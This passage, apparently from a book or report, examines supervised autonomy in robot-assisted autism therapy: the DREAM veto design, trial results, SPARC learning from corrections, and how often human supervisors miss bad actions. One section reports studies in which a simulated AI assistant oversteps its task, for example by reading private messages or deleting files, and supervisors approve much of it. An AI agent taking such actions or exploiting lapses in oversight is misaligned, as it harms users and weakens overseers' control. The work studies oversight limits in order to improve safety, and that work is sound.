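The therapist's screen shows the software's interpretation of what the child is doing, which helps to explain a strange proposal, but the therapist has to look away from the child to read it. *Understanding Emotions in Children with Developmental Disabilities during Robot Therapy Using EDA* describes another solution, also with a NAO, in which the robot recognises emotions by itself and shows the result in its eye lights. A therapist who disagrees can take over with a numeric keypad. The therapist can check the robot's reading without a screen, but the child sees the lights too. A standard NAO can make facial expressions only by changing its eye colour, so a child could easily mistake a status light for a mood.

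### Three layers of control

Esteban and colleagues' design shows why a supervisor cannot override every action before the robot takes it. Its control software has three layers, and the therapist's veto applies mainly to the middle one.

The reactive layer acts without the therapist's approval because its behaviour is either too urgent or too minor to ask about. It makes NAO blink, move slightly and turn towards sounds. If NAO loses its balance, this layer interrupts whatever else the robot is doing and tries to limit the damage from the fall.

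Small reflexes can still affect the therapy. In a joint-attention exercise, for example, a robot that glances at a slamming door gives the child a false cue. Esteban and colleagues reduce this risk by giving the script priority over reflexes in deciding where the robot looks during an exercise. The therapist can also override the script's choice.

The deliberative layer selects the actions that make up the therapy. It uses estimates of the child's behaviour, the next step in the script and any instructions from the therapist to produce the proposal on the screen.

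The self-monitoring layer sits above both. It passes the proposal to the therapist and returns the therapist's decision to the robot. Its designers also wanted it to raise an alarm when the robot should not act at all.

Therapists can also rule out certain behaviours for a particular child before the session, without having to react quickly during it. For example, a therapist could prohibit clapping if a child can't bear sudden noise. The prohibition still protects the child when the therapist turns round to pick up a toy, whereas the veto works only while somebody is looking at the screen.

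### Silence as consent, or no action without approval

DREAM's robot carries out each action unless the operator vetoes it within a window that Esteban and colleagues describe only as "short". A robot could instead wait for approval every time. A made-up session can illustrate how the two defaults fail in different ways.

Suppose the robot makes 80 proposals in a session, eight of them wrong, and the veto window is three seconds. The therapist is busy with the child during a quarter of the proposals, including two of the wrong ones. When she is watching the screen, she responds in one second and makes no mistakes. When she is busy, she takes ten seconds to return to it.

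| Default | Wrong actions that reach the child | Times the therapist has to respond | Total time the robot waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence counts as consent | 2 | 6 | 228 seconds |
| The same, but she speeds up every good proposal she sees | 2 | 60 | 120 seconds |
| Nothing happens without approval | 0 | 80 | 260 seconds |

The first and last rows have similar total waits, but the waiting feels very different. When silence counts as consent, the robot pauses for three seconds before nearly every action. When it needs approval, it usually responds after a second, but it stops for ten seconds 20 times in the session.

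Some of those long pauses would do no harm. If the therapist is comforting the child, the robot should probably be quiet anyway. At other times the delay is itself a mistake. DREAM's exercises use a teaching method in which the child gets a prompt, responds and is rewarded for the right response. If praise arrives ten seconds after the child waves, the child may already be doing something else, and the praise may seem to be for that.

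Approval also takes the therapist far more effort, with 80 responses instead of six. The engineers wanted every action to be therapeutically correct and the therapist's workload to be as low as possible, but here the two aims conflict. The zero in the table also depends on the therapist reading each proposal properly. After several dozen good ones, she might start approving them out of habit. If she let through a quarter of the wrong proposals, two would reach the child, the same number as when silence counts as consent.

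A longer veto window would give the therapist more time to catch errors but would make the robot slower. DREAM partly avoids this trade-off by letting her speed up proposals she already knows are fine, so the window can be fairly long without delaying those actions. However, as the second row shows, speeding up the robot this way requires most of the work of approving every action.

The defaults also differ when equipment fails. Esteban and colleagues report connection problems between the robot and the therapist's computer during the early sessions, and delays because the robot reacted slowly. They doubted that these problems had much effect on the children's performance. But if the connection dropped during a veto window, a rejection might never arrive. A robot that needs approval would wait, while one that acts unless the therapist objects could carry on, unless its designers had made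 it treat a lost connection differently from a therapist's silence.

The default can vary within a session. A robot could go ahead with routine steps and ask for approval before doing anything loud, unfamiliar or hard to undo. DREAM's working version was close to this, with scripted steps running automatically after the wait and the therapist initiating any attempt to re-engage a child. That division seems sensible, because the therapist had read the script before the session, and the software's interpretation of a child's behaviour is most likely to be wrong when she turns away.

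### The alarm and the white paper

Esteban and colleagues planned two kinds of alarm for the self-monitoring layer. The robot would trigger an internal alarm if it detected that it could not act because of a technical limit or an ethical problem. The therapist would trigger an external alarm by overruling the robot's choice. They had not decided whether the therapist should do this openly or without the child noticing, for instance by using code words.

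After an internal alarm, the robot was to switch to neutral behaviour and call the therapist. A frozen robot might look unnatural, and in an imitation game it could confuse the child. If NAO stops with one arm in the air, she may think this is the next pose to copy. A robot that lowers its arm, blinks and looks at her is easier for her to understand while the therapist takes over. Neutral behaviour is suitable only when the robot can't determine what to do next. If the movement itself is dangerous, the robot has to stop moving.

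By 2019, the team had built only part of this. The therapist could overrule proposals from the screen, and the self-monitoring software logged the session, but the robot's own alarm was still only planned. DREAM was due to give the Commission a report on the self-monitoring system that year. It delivered a white paper instead, on the grounds that the technology was not mature enough to build a system that could monitor the robot's decisions and prevent harmful ones.

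The white paper uses three situations to show what such a system would have to handle. In the first, a user makes a request, such as "Give me a drink", and the robot can ask what kind. If the user instead tells it to drive over a pedestrian, the robot should refuse, and asking which pedestrian would be badly wrong.

The second situation is exposure therapy for a phobia, in which patients face what they fear in increasing doses. They are supposed to feel some short-term distress because it helps them in the long term. A robot with a simple rule against upsetting people would refuse to take part, and an alarm that responded to any sign of distress would go off even when the treatment was working. But the alarm couldn't ignore distress altogether, because it would then miss a frightened child who needed help. To tell whether distress was part of the treatment or a sign that the patient needed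 help, the robot would need to know the aim of the treatment and how this patient was likely to react.

In the third case, a child tells the robot a secret. Usually the robot should keep it, but if the child reveals abuse, the robot may need to tell someone. The best technology available in 2019 was "crude keyword spotting". After spotting a keyword, a service would often pass the data indiscriminately to its owners or managers.

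Language models have since made some of this much easier. A current model would refuse the request about the pedestrian, and can do far more with a child's words than look for keywords. This helps less with a three-year-old who doesn't speak, because the robot has to recognise her distress from her face and movements.

DREAM's researchers needed their robot to behave ethically at all times but had no technical means of ensuring that, so they "settled on keeping a therapist in the action selection loop". They also considered having the robot hand over to a person only when it recognised an ethical decision. This would be easier to use on a large scale, since nobody would have to check routine actions, but it requires much of the perception and reasoning that the robot lacked.

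### Clinical trials

DREAM began with a remote-controlled robot, partly to get results to compare with those of the later system. Eleven autistic children aged three to five took part. Each had six to eight baseline sessions, in which a human partner gave no feedback, then eight sessions with a human partner and eight with the robot, in random order.

The results varied by task. In turn-taking, the robot seemed to do as well as the human partner or better, especially with children who started with weak skills. In joint attention, most children did about equally well with either partner. In imitation, Esteban and colleagues found the robot less effective, although the team later noted that most children had already imitated well in the baseline sessions, which left little room for improvement.

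Children looked at the robot more than at the human partner during imitation. Both helpful and unhelpful behaviour also seemed more frequent with the robot. A robot that gets more of a reaction from a child may therefore also give the supervising therapist more to deal with.

The second phase compared the supervised autonomous robot with human therapy in a randomised trial. By the 2019 interim report, the team had recruited 27 children, most through organisations in Cluj-Napoca, Romania, and 21 had completed the programme. Both groups improved in imitation and turn-taking, with no significant difference between them. Scores for joint attention did not improve significantly. Scores for the severity of autism symptoms fell in both groups, but judging by the statistics, this comparison covered only 11 children, six in human therapy and five with the robot.

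With so few children, "no significant difference" is weak evidence that the treatments work equally well. If the 27 children were split as evenly as possible, a simple test would detect a difference between the groups only if it reached about 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call a large effect. The robot could have been noticeably worse or better without the trial showing it.

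An equivalence trial deals with this problem by testing whether a difference is small enough to ignore. The researchers set that margin in advance, then check whether the whole plausible range for the true difference falls within it. A copy of the trial's registry entry on Syfrah describes this design, with a target of 70 children aged three to six and a "semi-autonomous" robot.

The final results came out in December 2025 in *Efficacy and effectiveness of robot-assisted therapy for autism spectrum disorder* (David, Baxter and colleagues, 2025), which reports two trials. In the first, 69 children with an average age of 4.4 had 12 sessions in a clinic (the registry entry had planned eight). Robot-assisted therapy produced outcomes equivalent to those of conventional treatment, and the children were significantly more engaged. In the second, 63 children with an average age of 5.9 had five sessions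 with a simpler set-up designed for schools or homes. Outcomes were again equivalent to those of standard treatment.

These results are much better evidence that robot therapy can match human therapy on the skills it trains than of how much either one helps. The Star's *Robots are teaching autistic children social skills and it's actually working* (2026) reports that the researchers cautioned they had no control group of children who received no therapy. Small children learn to imitate and take turns as they get older, and they also get used to the tests. Two treatments that both did very little would appear equivalent, a particular concern when the treatment lasts only five sessions.

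Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. The review *Artificial intelligence, autism care, and health equity* rates robot-assisted therapy the best supported of the interventions it covers, but urges caution because both trials showed equivalence, not superiority. *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* pooled five other trials, covering 151 autistic children, and found an average advantage for robots of 0.45 standard deviations in social and communication skills. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.52 to 1.42, so robots could be much better, no different, or worse.

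It is also unclear how long any gains last. Another randomised trial added a robot to an established treatment, pivotal response treatment. The groups did not differ in general social and communication skills straight after treatment, but three months later the children who had worked with the robot had made the largest gains.

### What the trials can say about supervision

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the veto. DREAM's trials compared conventional therapy with a combination of robot, software and supervisor. Byford notes in *Robot-assisted therapy may help kids with autism* that a human therapist supervised the robot-assisted therapy. Equivalent outcomes could mean that the robot's proposals were nearly always good and the therapist had little to correct. They could also mean that the therapist caught many bad proposals, in which case removing the therapist would be a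 serious mistake. Bad actions may even have got through fairly often without affecting the average score.

An average score is also a poor way to detect the harm that supervision is supposed to prevent. If the robot badly frightened one child in one session, the group's average imitation score might hardly change.

Session records would be more informative. The software logs what the robot does, so researchers could count how many proposals therapists replaced, and independent therapists could watch the videos for bad actions that nobody stopped. For a direct test, the same therapists could use the same robot with each of the two defaults. A trial in which young children worked with a robot that nobody could overrule would be hard to justify, but the rejected proposals already show some of what that robot would have done.

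The trials also do not establish whether supervised autonomy saves much labour, which it was meant to do. In DREAM's protocol, an adult mediator sat with the child whether the child's partner was a robot or a person. To find out how much work the robot saves, researchers would have to measure the therapists' time and effort as well as the children's skills.

### What therapists and the public thought

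The closest DREAM came to measuring the therapists' side was a small survey. The team interviewed four therapists by email after they had used the system for an average of six months, and asked them to rate it out of five:

| | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Satisfying | 3.6 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Easy to use | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Easy to learn | 3.8 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

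The averages come from only four therapists and hide large differences between them. Satisfaction averaged 3.6, with scores ranging from 2.4 to 4.0, so three therapists must have been fairly happy, scoring it about 4.0, while the fourth was not. The scores for ease of learning vary even more, which could be a problem for a clinic that needs all its staff to be able to overrule the robot.

The therapists considered the system safe and acceptable, and thought that automatic detection of the child's behaviour could reduce their workload. They wanted more accurate recognition, less technical complexity and a simpler screen. The team acknowledged that very few people could meet the full system's technical requirements, and developed a reduced version for tablets. The child uses one tablet and the caregiver monitors NAO from another, so the caregiver can set up an activity without leaving the child.

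The project's public opinion survey of 416 people found far more support for therapy robots than for robots that replace therapists. Its questions about acceptability and replacement cannot help a designer choose between the two defaults. Peca (2016), another study within the project, found that parents not directly involved with autistic children were more accepting of the robots than parents who were.

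## Robots that learn from the supervisor's corrections

A therapist's veto corrects one action, but the robot may soon propose it again. DREAM project researchers at Plymouth University wanted each correction to improve later proposals so that the supervisor would gradually have less to do. They called their method SPARC, for Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies. It works rather like predictive text on a phone, which suggests words, lets the person typing choose, and adapts to those choices.

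### Why the robot can't learn by trial and error

Machines usually learn which actions work through reinforcement learning. A program tries actions, receives a numerical reward or penalty for the results, and gradually comes to favour the actions that bring the highest rewards. This suits games and simulators, where failure does no harm, but a therapy robot would have to make its mistakes with a child. For example, it would have to play loud music to a withdrawn child to learn whether the music is upsetting. A child who loses trust in the robot may not regain it. Simulators are little help because nobody can simulate a child's reactions well enough.

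Trial and error would also be slow. The Plymouth group built a tutoring robot that had 655 possible actions and made about eight proposals a minute. At that rate, it would need about 82 minutes to try every action once, and would then have data on each one in only a single situation.

DREAM's engineers considered several safer versions. A person can reward or punish the robot after each action, but the robot has to do the wrong thing before anyone can punish it. Programmers can forbid dangerous actions in advance, but they cannot list every combination of action and situation that might upset a child. The robot can also learn from recordings of Wizard of Oz sessions. That avoids experiments on children, but a robot that stops learning when the recordings end can't adapt if a child's behaviour changes.

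With SPARC, the therapist corrects the robot before it acts. She can reject loud music, for example, before the child hears it, and the robot still learns that it was a bad idea. But the robot carries out any action she doesn't reject, so when she looks away, it is experimenting on the child without her supervision.

### The algorithm

SPARC repeats one short loop:

```
memory = empty
repeat:
    s = the current situation
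    a = the action that memory rates best in s
    show a to the supervisor and wait a few seconds
    if the supervisor chooses another action b:
        do b, and store (s, b, good)
    else if the supervisor cancels a:
        do nothing, and store (s, a, bad)
    else:
        do a, and store (s, a, good)
    update the policy from memory
```

The policy is the rule that links situations to actions. The robot's memory is empty at the start, so it has nothing to propose and the supervisor picks every action, as in Wizard of Oz control. The supervisor can start an action at any time without waiting for a proposal.

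The loop works with different learning methods. The researchers used a neural network in 2015, a table of values in 2017, and a comparison with stored examples in 2019. *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*, by Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues, describes the 2019 version, in which a NAO robot tutored schoolchildren in a game about food webs. Ten animals on a touchscreen lost energy and died unless the child moved them to something they could eat. The robot could congratulate or encourage the child, repeat the rules, draw attention to an item, or move an animal close to its food as a hint.

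The robot described each situation with 210 numbers between 0 and 1, such as each animal's energy and its distance from other items. When the teacher chose an action on her tablet, she also marked what it depended on. If she moved the mouse towards the wheat because the mouse was hungry, she would mark the mouse's energy, say 0.2, and its distance from the wheat, say 0.6. The robot would then ignore the other 208 numbers when comparing later situations with this one. If the mouse's energy was 0.3 and the distance was still 0.6, the match would be close whatever the wolf was doing, and the robot would probably propose the same action. If the energy was 0.9, the match would be poor. Without these marks the robot would need far more examples, because two moments in a game rarely match on all 210 numbers.

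### One minute of tutoring

Senft and colleagues published a log of the first minute of play with the 23rd child the robot tutored under supervision. The table shows the robot's first six proposals and what it would store after each, assuming "wait" counts as cancelling the proposal.

| Time | What had just happened | Robot's proposal | Teacher's response | What the robot stores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
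| 6.6 s | The frog ate a fly | Congratulate | Wait | Congratulating: bad |
| 14.6 s | The fly ate an apple | Encourage | Confirms | Encouraging: good |
| 20.6 s | The snake ate the bird | Congratulate | Moves the dragonfly towards the fly instead | Moving the dragonfly: good |
| 30.7 s | The child offered the dragonfly an apple | Encourage | Wait | Encouraging: bad |
| 34.7 s | The child picked up the wolf | Repeat the rules | Wait | Repeating the rules: bad |
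| 38.3 s | The child picked up the grasshopper | Congratulate | Moves the mouse towards the wheat instead | Moving the mouse: good |

The hint about the mouse worked. The child tried a few other animals and then fed the mouse some wheat. The robot proposed congratulating the child, and the teacher confirmed within a second. After the hint about the dragonfly, the child kept offering it an apple, so that hint failed, at least in that minute.

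The first row shows that some corrections depend on small differences in timing. The teacher told the robot to wait, then a second and a half later had it congratulate the child anyway, just after another successful feeding. The robot therefore stored congratulating as bad in one situation and good in another 2.5 seconds later. It can distinguish the two situations only because some of its 210 numbers record how recently things happened.

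The robot had already learned from sessions with 22 other children, but the teacher accepted only two of the eight proposals it made in that minute.

### Two tests without a child

In 2015, the group first tested whether learning reduces the supervisor's workload. In the experiment, which Senft, Baxter and colleagues report in *SPARC*, ten people from a robotics research group each supervised a NAO robot for two ten-minute sessions. A second NAO played the child and sorted pictures of faces into happy and sad. Software gave this second robot levels of engagement and motivation, which fell if the supervised robot did nothing. Too much encouragement could frustrate the simulated child, so the supervisor couldn't praise it all the time.

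The supervised robot had four options: prompt the child, give positive feedback, give negative feedback, or wait. It displayed its choice with a three-second countdown. In one session it learned from the supervisor's decisions, and in the other it chose at random. Half the participants had the sessions in the reverse order.

| | Learning robot first | Random robot first |
|---|---|---|
| Actions corrected, learning robot | 31% | 46% |
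| Actions corrected, random robot | 68% | 50% |
| Lightness of workload out of 7, learning robot | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Lightness of workload out of 7, random robot | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| "Child's" right answers minus wrong ones, learning robot | 29.4 | 34.8 |
| "Child's" right answers minus wrong ones, random robot | 38.0 | 24.3 |

Supervisors rated the learning robot as less work whichever robot they used first, but with so few people the difference was clear only for those who started with the random robot. The "child" did better in the second session regardless of the order, so the supervisors were learning too.

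The correction rates are harder to interpret. People who began with the random robot corrected only half of its actions. If only one of the four options was suitable each time and the robot chose among them equally often, about three-quarters of its actions would have needed correcting. Perhaps two options were often acceptable. But these sessions also had the lowest scores, so people may have left poor choices uncorrected. A low correction rate therefore does not by itself show that a robot's proposals are good.

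The experiment was also an easy test, because it compared SPARC with a robot that acted at random and nobody had to comfort a real child while watching the countdown. Senft and colleagues acknowledge that SPARC reduces how often the therapist has to step in but not how much attention she has to pay.

In *Supervised autonomy for online learning in human-robot interaction*, Senft, Baxter and colleagues (2017) compared SPARC with a stronger alternative, interactive reinforcement learning. In that method, a person rewards or punishes the robot after it acts and can direct its attention to useful objects. Forty adults, most of whom knew little about robots or machine learning, taught a simulated robot to bake a cake in six steps. The task had more than 10,000 possible states and many ways to fail, such as putting the spoon in the oven. Each person had three sessions with each method. With SPARC,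 the robot looked at the object or place it was about to use, and the person had two seconds to click on something else.

In the first session, the median teaching time was 9 minutes with SPARC and 16 with the other method. Participants using SPARC taught the robot to bake the cake unaided in 79 of 120 sessions, whereas only five of the 40 participants ever achieved this with the other method. SPARC users also had fewer failures while teaching and reported a lower workload.

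In the most informative comparison, one of the researchers, an expert, taught the robot five times with each method, using the best possible strategy. Teaching took 36 seconds with SPARC and four and a half minutes with the rival method. The robot never failed with SPARC, but failed about three times per session with the rival method. Even an ideal teacher can't prevent failures if she can respond only after the robot has acted.

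The gap for ordinary users is probably exaggerated. In the original study of the rival method, by Thomaz and Breazeal, only one of 13 participants failed to teach the task. Senft and colleagues recruited participants who knew less about machine learning, and had to rebuild the kitchen without the original code. SPARC users could also command every action, while users of the rival method could not even send the robot to another part of the kitchen. Part of SPARC's advantage may therefore come from remote control. Senft and colleagues reply that their robot did more than replay commands, because it dropped needless detours and could pick up the task from any point on the route.

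### Teaching a robot to tutor

The school study tested whether a robot could learn from one person's corrections and then do without her. It included 75 children aged eight to ten from two primary schools in Plymouth, with 25 in each of three conditions:

- The passive robot explained the game and then offered no help.
- The supervised robot learned through SPARC while a teacher watched and corrected it.
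- The autonomous robot used what the supervised robot had learned, with software that accepted every proposal after a short delay.

One psychology PhD student taught the robot throughout. She knew little about machine learning and did not know what the researchers expected to find, although she later became a co-author. For ethical reasons, she and another experimenter stayed in the room for every session, out of the child's view, including the sessions in which the robot acted autonomously and no one vetted its actions.

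Before and after the game, children drew links between animals and their food. Of 120 possible links, 25 were right, and the scoring subtracted what a child would get by guessing. A child with five right links and three wrong ones scored 0.17, where 1 was perfect. The researchers then calculated what share of the missing knowledge each child had gained:

learning gain = (final score − initial score) / (1 − initial score)

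Children learned about as much with the passive robot, which offered no help (average gain 0.12), as with the supervised robot (0.11) and the autonomous robot (0.14), which gave advice. Gain is measured as a share of the possible improvement, so a child who started at 0.17 and gained 0.12 would finish at about 0.27.

Children discovered more correct pairs of animals and food with either active robot than with the passive one. Senft's earlier *Teaching Robots Social Autonomy From In Situ Human Supervision* (2018) put the improvement in game measures at 10 to 30%. The autonomous robot reproduced the teacher's timing for each type of action, such as how soon after a feeding it congratulated the child, but not how often she used each type.

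Still, Senft and colleagues concede that a random or hand-written policy might have worked as well, because they compared the learned behaviour only with no help. The study shows that a robot can learn much of a teacher's style in a little over three hours, but it doesn't establish whether that style was worth learning.

The supervisor's workload stayed about the same over the 25 children, although the researchers had expected it to fall. She accepted and rejected about as many proposals at the end as at the beginning, and started about as many actions herself. Her diary helps explain why. By the third session she was cancelling everything "in order to avoid inappropriate suggestions". From about the twelfth session she trusted the robot more, but she later wrote that she still tended to block its suggestions "even when they are valid". The researchers attribute this to the robot proposing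 actions too often, which sometimes left her no time to judge them properly.

She nevertheless reported that the work had become easier, and the researchers noticed that she had started typing notes on a laptop while glancing at the robot's controls. She may have become better at the job, or she may have been paying less attention to it. To find out which, somebody would have to count the bad proposals she let through, because a workload questionnaire only measures how demanding the work felt.

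### What the robot learns from silence

SPARC treats silence as approval and learns from it. In the 2017 version, an action that nobody opposed earned a reward of 0.25, and an action the person chose instead earned 0.5. Giving silence a smaller reward is sensible, but it still made the action more likely next time. The 2019 version gave a reward of 1 to both accepted proposals and actions the teacher had chosen, and −1 to refused proposals.

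Senft and colleagues acknowledge that if the teacher misses a wrong action, the robot learns it and somebody has to correct it later. In their kitchen, this sometimes left the robot moving left and then right in a loop until the person intervened.

A therapist would probably miss the robot's mistakes most often in the situations where it most needs correcting, because those situations also keep the therapist busy. Suppose a child turns away in distress and the robot proposes clapping. The therapist is comforting the child and doesn't see the proposal, so the robot claps and stores clapping as the right response. The next time the child turns away, this example is the closest match in memory, so the robot proposes clapping again, and the therapist is again likely to be busy comforting the child.

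An overloaded supervisor causes the opposite error. When the PhD student cancelled valid proposals because they came too fast, the robot stored good actions as bad ones. It could not distinguish these cancellations from objections to the actions themselves.

A simple remedy would be for the robot to carry out a proposed action when the supervisor doesn't respond, but not to learn from the lack of response. The robot would generally learn more slowly, and a supervisor who wanted to teach it would have to confirm good proposals as well as reject bad ones. But learning would not have slowed in the published minute of tutoring, because the teacher responded to every proposal. Supervisors could also correct the record after the session, when there is no child to look after. Neither change would stop an action the supervisor missed from reaching the child, but both would make the robot less likely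 to repeat it.

### One supervisor's habits

A robot that learns from one person also learns that person's habits. In the kitchen experiment, people used 47 different strategies in their 79 successful sessions, and it hardly mattered which one the robot learned because they all produced a baked cake. In therapy, the differences could matter a lot. If a therapist gives quiet children less encouragement than talkative ones, the robot may keep doing so after she leaves the clinic. If two therapists with different styles train the same robot, it may switch between their styles depending on whose example matches the current situation.

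Imitation does have a safety benefit. The tutoring robot never used a type of action that its teacher had never used, so a therapist who avoids clapping altogether would probably get a robot that doesn't clap. Senft and colleagues also see an advantage in letting teachers and therapists shape a robot without engineers, but that removes a second person who might catch mistakes. A clinic using such a robot would be wise to have another therapist review what the robot has learned before anyone relaxes the supervision.

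None of these studies tested SPARC as a treatment for vulnerable patients. The 2015 experiment used a robot in place of the child, and the 2017 one involved adults and a simulated kitchen. In the schools, children with special educational needs could play with the robot, but the researchers left them out of the data. DREAM's engineers kept SPARC outside the core therapy software while developing it, and planned to try it in settings closer to therapy before deciding whether to add it. DREAM's clinical results are therefore not evidence that learning from corrections works with autistic children.

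### Robots that ask for help

A robot that asks for help when it is unsure can also learn from the help it gets. Chernova and Veloso designed a learning method in which the robot estimates its confidence in each decision and, if the estimate is too low, asks a person to demonstrate what to do. Senft and colleagues cite this method as a forerunner of their own.

How well this works depends on where the designer sets the confidence threshold. In the earlier made-up session, eight of the 80 proposals were wrong. If the robot asks whenever its confidence is below 80%, and this covers six of the wrong proposals and 14 of the good ones, the therapist answers 20 questions instead of approving 80 proposals, but two wrong actions still reach the child. A higher threshold might catch those two, but the robot would ask more questions. With a high enough threshold, it would ask about everything, and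 the therapist would be back to approving each action.

SPARC's stored examples could be used to measure the robot's confidence. If no example resembles the current situation, the robot could stop and ask the supervisor, and it could treat silence as consent only in familiar situations. This would help when a child does something new, but not with the robot that had learned to clap at a distressed child, because its memory would contain a close match marked "good". Each error the supervisor misses would raise the robot's measured confidence and make it less likely to ask.

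The person must also be able to give the help the robot needs. In the kitchen experiment, the rival method gave the robot a simple way to ask for help. When it rated several objects about equally, it looked at each of them so that the teacher could direct it to one. Most people still failed to teach it the task, largely because they did not reward correct actions consistently. They could see that the robot was unsure about an object, but could not directly tell it to go somewhere else.

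A robot that asks questions also decides when to interrupt. Senft and colleagues cite work by Cakmak and Thomaz suggesting that this can frustrate or confuse the person teaching it. In a therapy room, the robot is likely to be least sure when the child does something unexpected, which is when the therapist has the least time to answer.

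## How much a supervisor can notice and stop in time

A veto protects a child only if the therapist sees the bad proposal, realises what is wrong with it and rejects it before the window closes. Engineers measure how often a brake or a sensor fails, and under what conditions. The supervisor is also part of the robot's safety system, and psychologists have been measuring how people fail at this kind of job since the 1940s.

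### Three ways to miss an error

People get worse at watching for a rare event the longer they watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reported the classic experiment in 1948, following wartime concern about radar operators who missed submarines. For two hours, his volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial, one step a second, and had to press a key whenever it jumped two steps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, and did slightly worse after that.

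Even in a short, engaging therapy session, a supervisor may miss a robot's rare mistakes, because people can miss rare events when they are fresh. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. As a robot improves and makes fewer mistakes, its supervisor is therefore likely to miss a larger share of them.

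People also come to rely on a machine that is usually right. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested this in a flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines and sometimes failed to deal with a fault. They caught only 33% of these failures when the system's reliability stayed constant, compared with 82% when it varied. When watching the engines was their only task, they caught nearly all of them. A therapist who has a child to look after, and whose robot has behaved well for weeks, is close to the condition in which participants caught the fewest failures.

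Finally, people who hand over control lose track of what is going on and need time to catch up. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulated self-driving car to take over when there was no emergency. The median takeover took about 4.6 seconds, or 6 seconds if the driver had been reading, and the slowest took nearly 26 seconds. A therapist who looks up after comforting a child must similarly remember where the script was, read what the robot proposes and decide whether it suits the child's changed mood. She would often need longer than a three-second window allows.

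### People supervising AI agents

More recent evidence comes from AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as booking travel or writing code with little help. As with a therapy robot, a person has to spot the occasional bad action among many good ones.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group of 34 had to approve or refuse every action. They blocked only 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the tasks, even though the assistant waited for each answer and they didn't have a child to watch at the same time. Twelve of the 34 let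 the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet.

Asking people less often didn't help. In a second group, a language model approved eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went too far. Participants blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions. A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They blocked only about 40%, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions that the assistant asked about. All three groups felt they had a lot of control.

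Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Nothing real was at stake, and a traveller might welcome the unrequested call to the airport that 30 of the 34 people in the first group approved. Playing loud music to a distressed child is a clearer error, but a therapist has less time to catch it than Yan's participants, who spent about eight seconds on each decision when they had to approve everything.

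Experienced and active supervisors can miss faults too. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected the results, but often didn't run the test that would have exposed the fault. They were about equally confident on every task, even though they found far more defects on some than on others. A clinic therefore can't judge how well its therapists supervise by asking how confident they feel.

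Showing supervisors more information does not necessarily help them catch errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that people missed small but important errors when the screen listed all of an agent's steps with summaries in between. Requests for approval also compete for supervisors' attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two systems, one that refers five actions a day to a reviewer and one that refers 500. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the second system's reviewer may be clicking "approve" out of habit, even though referring more actions sounds safer.

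*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most work on human oversight consists of either controlled studies of artificial tasks or conceptual argument. People may supervise differently when they know the job and care about the result. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), data from the AI company Anthropic suggest that experienced users let agents act without approval more often, but also interrupt them more often. They seem to watch for trouble instead of vetting each action. That may be a sensible use of limited attention if a late interruption can still prevent the harm, which it may not when the robot is working with a frightened child.

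### What a 90% catch rate means

Suppose a therapy robot proposes 200 actions in a session and 5% of them are bad. If the therapist catches nine of the ten bad ones, one reaches the child. A child who attends 12 sessions, as in DREAM's clinic trial, would experience about 12 bad actions.

The next table shows results for other catch rates. The third column gives the chance of catching all ten if misses are independent. At a 90% catch rate, that chance is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%.

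| Bad proposals caught | Bad actions per session | Sessions with at least one | Bad actions in 12 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1 | 10% | 1.2 |
| 90% | 1 | 65% | 12 |
| 75% | 2.5 | 94% | 30 |
| 60% | 4 | 99% | 48 |
| 33% | 6.7 | over 99% | 80 |

Mackworth's volunteers managed roughly 75% after the first half-hour, Yan's first group 60%, and the participants who relied on a steady automatic system 33%. Nobody has published the figure for therapists, and these tasks were very different from therapy, so the rows aren't predictions. But they suggest that 90% is a demanding target rather than a cautious assumption.

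Making the robot better helps less than one might expect, because a supervisor can miss a larger share of bad proposals when they are rare. If engineers reduced bad proposals from 5% to 1%, the therapist would face two per session instead of ten. If she caught 90% of them, 0.2 per session would get through, or one every five sessions. If she missed 30% because they had become so rare, as in Wolfe's experiment, 0.6 per session would get through, three times as many.

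The catch rate also depends on the length of the window. Suppose the therapist glances at the screen every six seconds and needs one second to read a proposal and reject it. With a four-second window, she has to glance within three seconds of when the proposal appears, which happens half the time.

| Veto window | Bad proposals caught | Bad actions per session | Total wait if every window runs out |
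|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 17% | 8.3 | 6 min 40 s |
| 4 seconds | 50% | 5 | 13 min 20 s |
| 6.4 seconds | 90% | 1 | 21 min 20 s |
| 7 seconds | 100% | 0 | 23 min 20 s |

At the Plymouth tutoring robot's pace of about eight proposals a minute, 200 proposals take 25 minutes. With a 6.4-second window, the robot would spend more than 21 of those minutes waiting. The perfect score in the last row is also misleading, because it depends on the therapist glancing at the screen on schedule and never misjudging a proposal. If a child starts crying and she looks away for 20 seconds, no practical window is long enough.

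The calculation gives all bad actions equal weight, although slightly late praise does little harm and a sudden noise might end the session. A designer could protect children more by removing the few actions that could seriously upset them than by lengthening the window for all 200 actions.

### Several robots for one supervisor

A clinic that wants to save labour might ask one therapist to supervise several robots. Roboticists estimate how many a person can manage with a formula for what they call fan-out. It uses a robot's neglect time (how long it can work alone) and interaction time, the time a person needs to get it going again:

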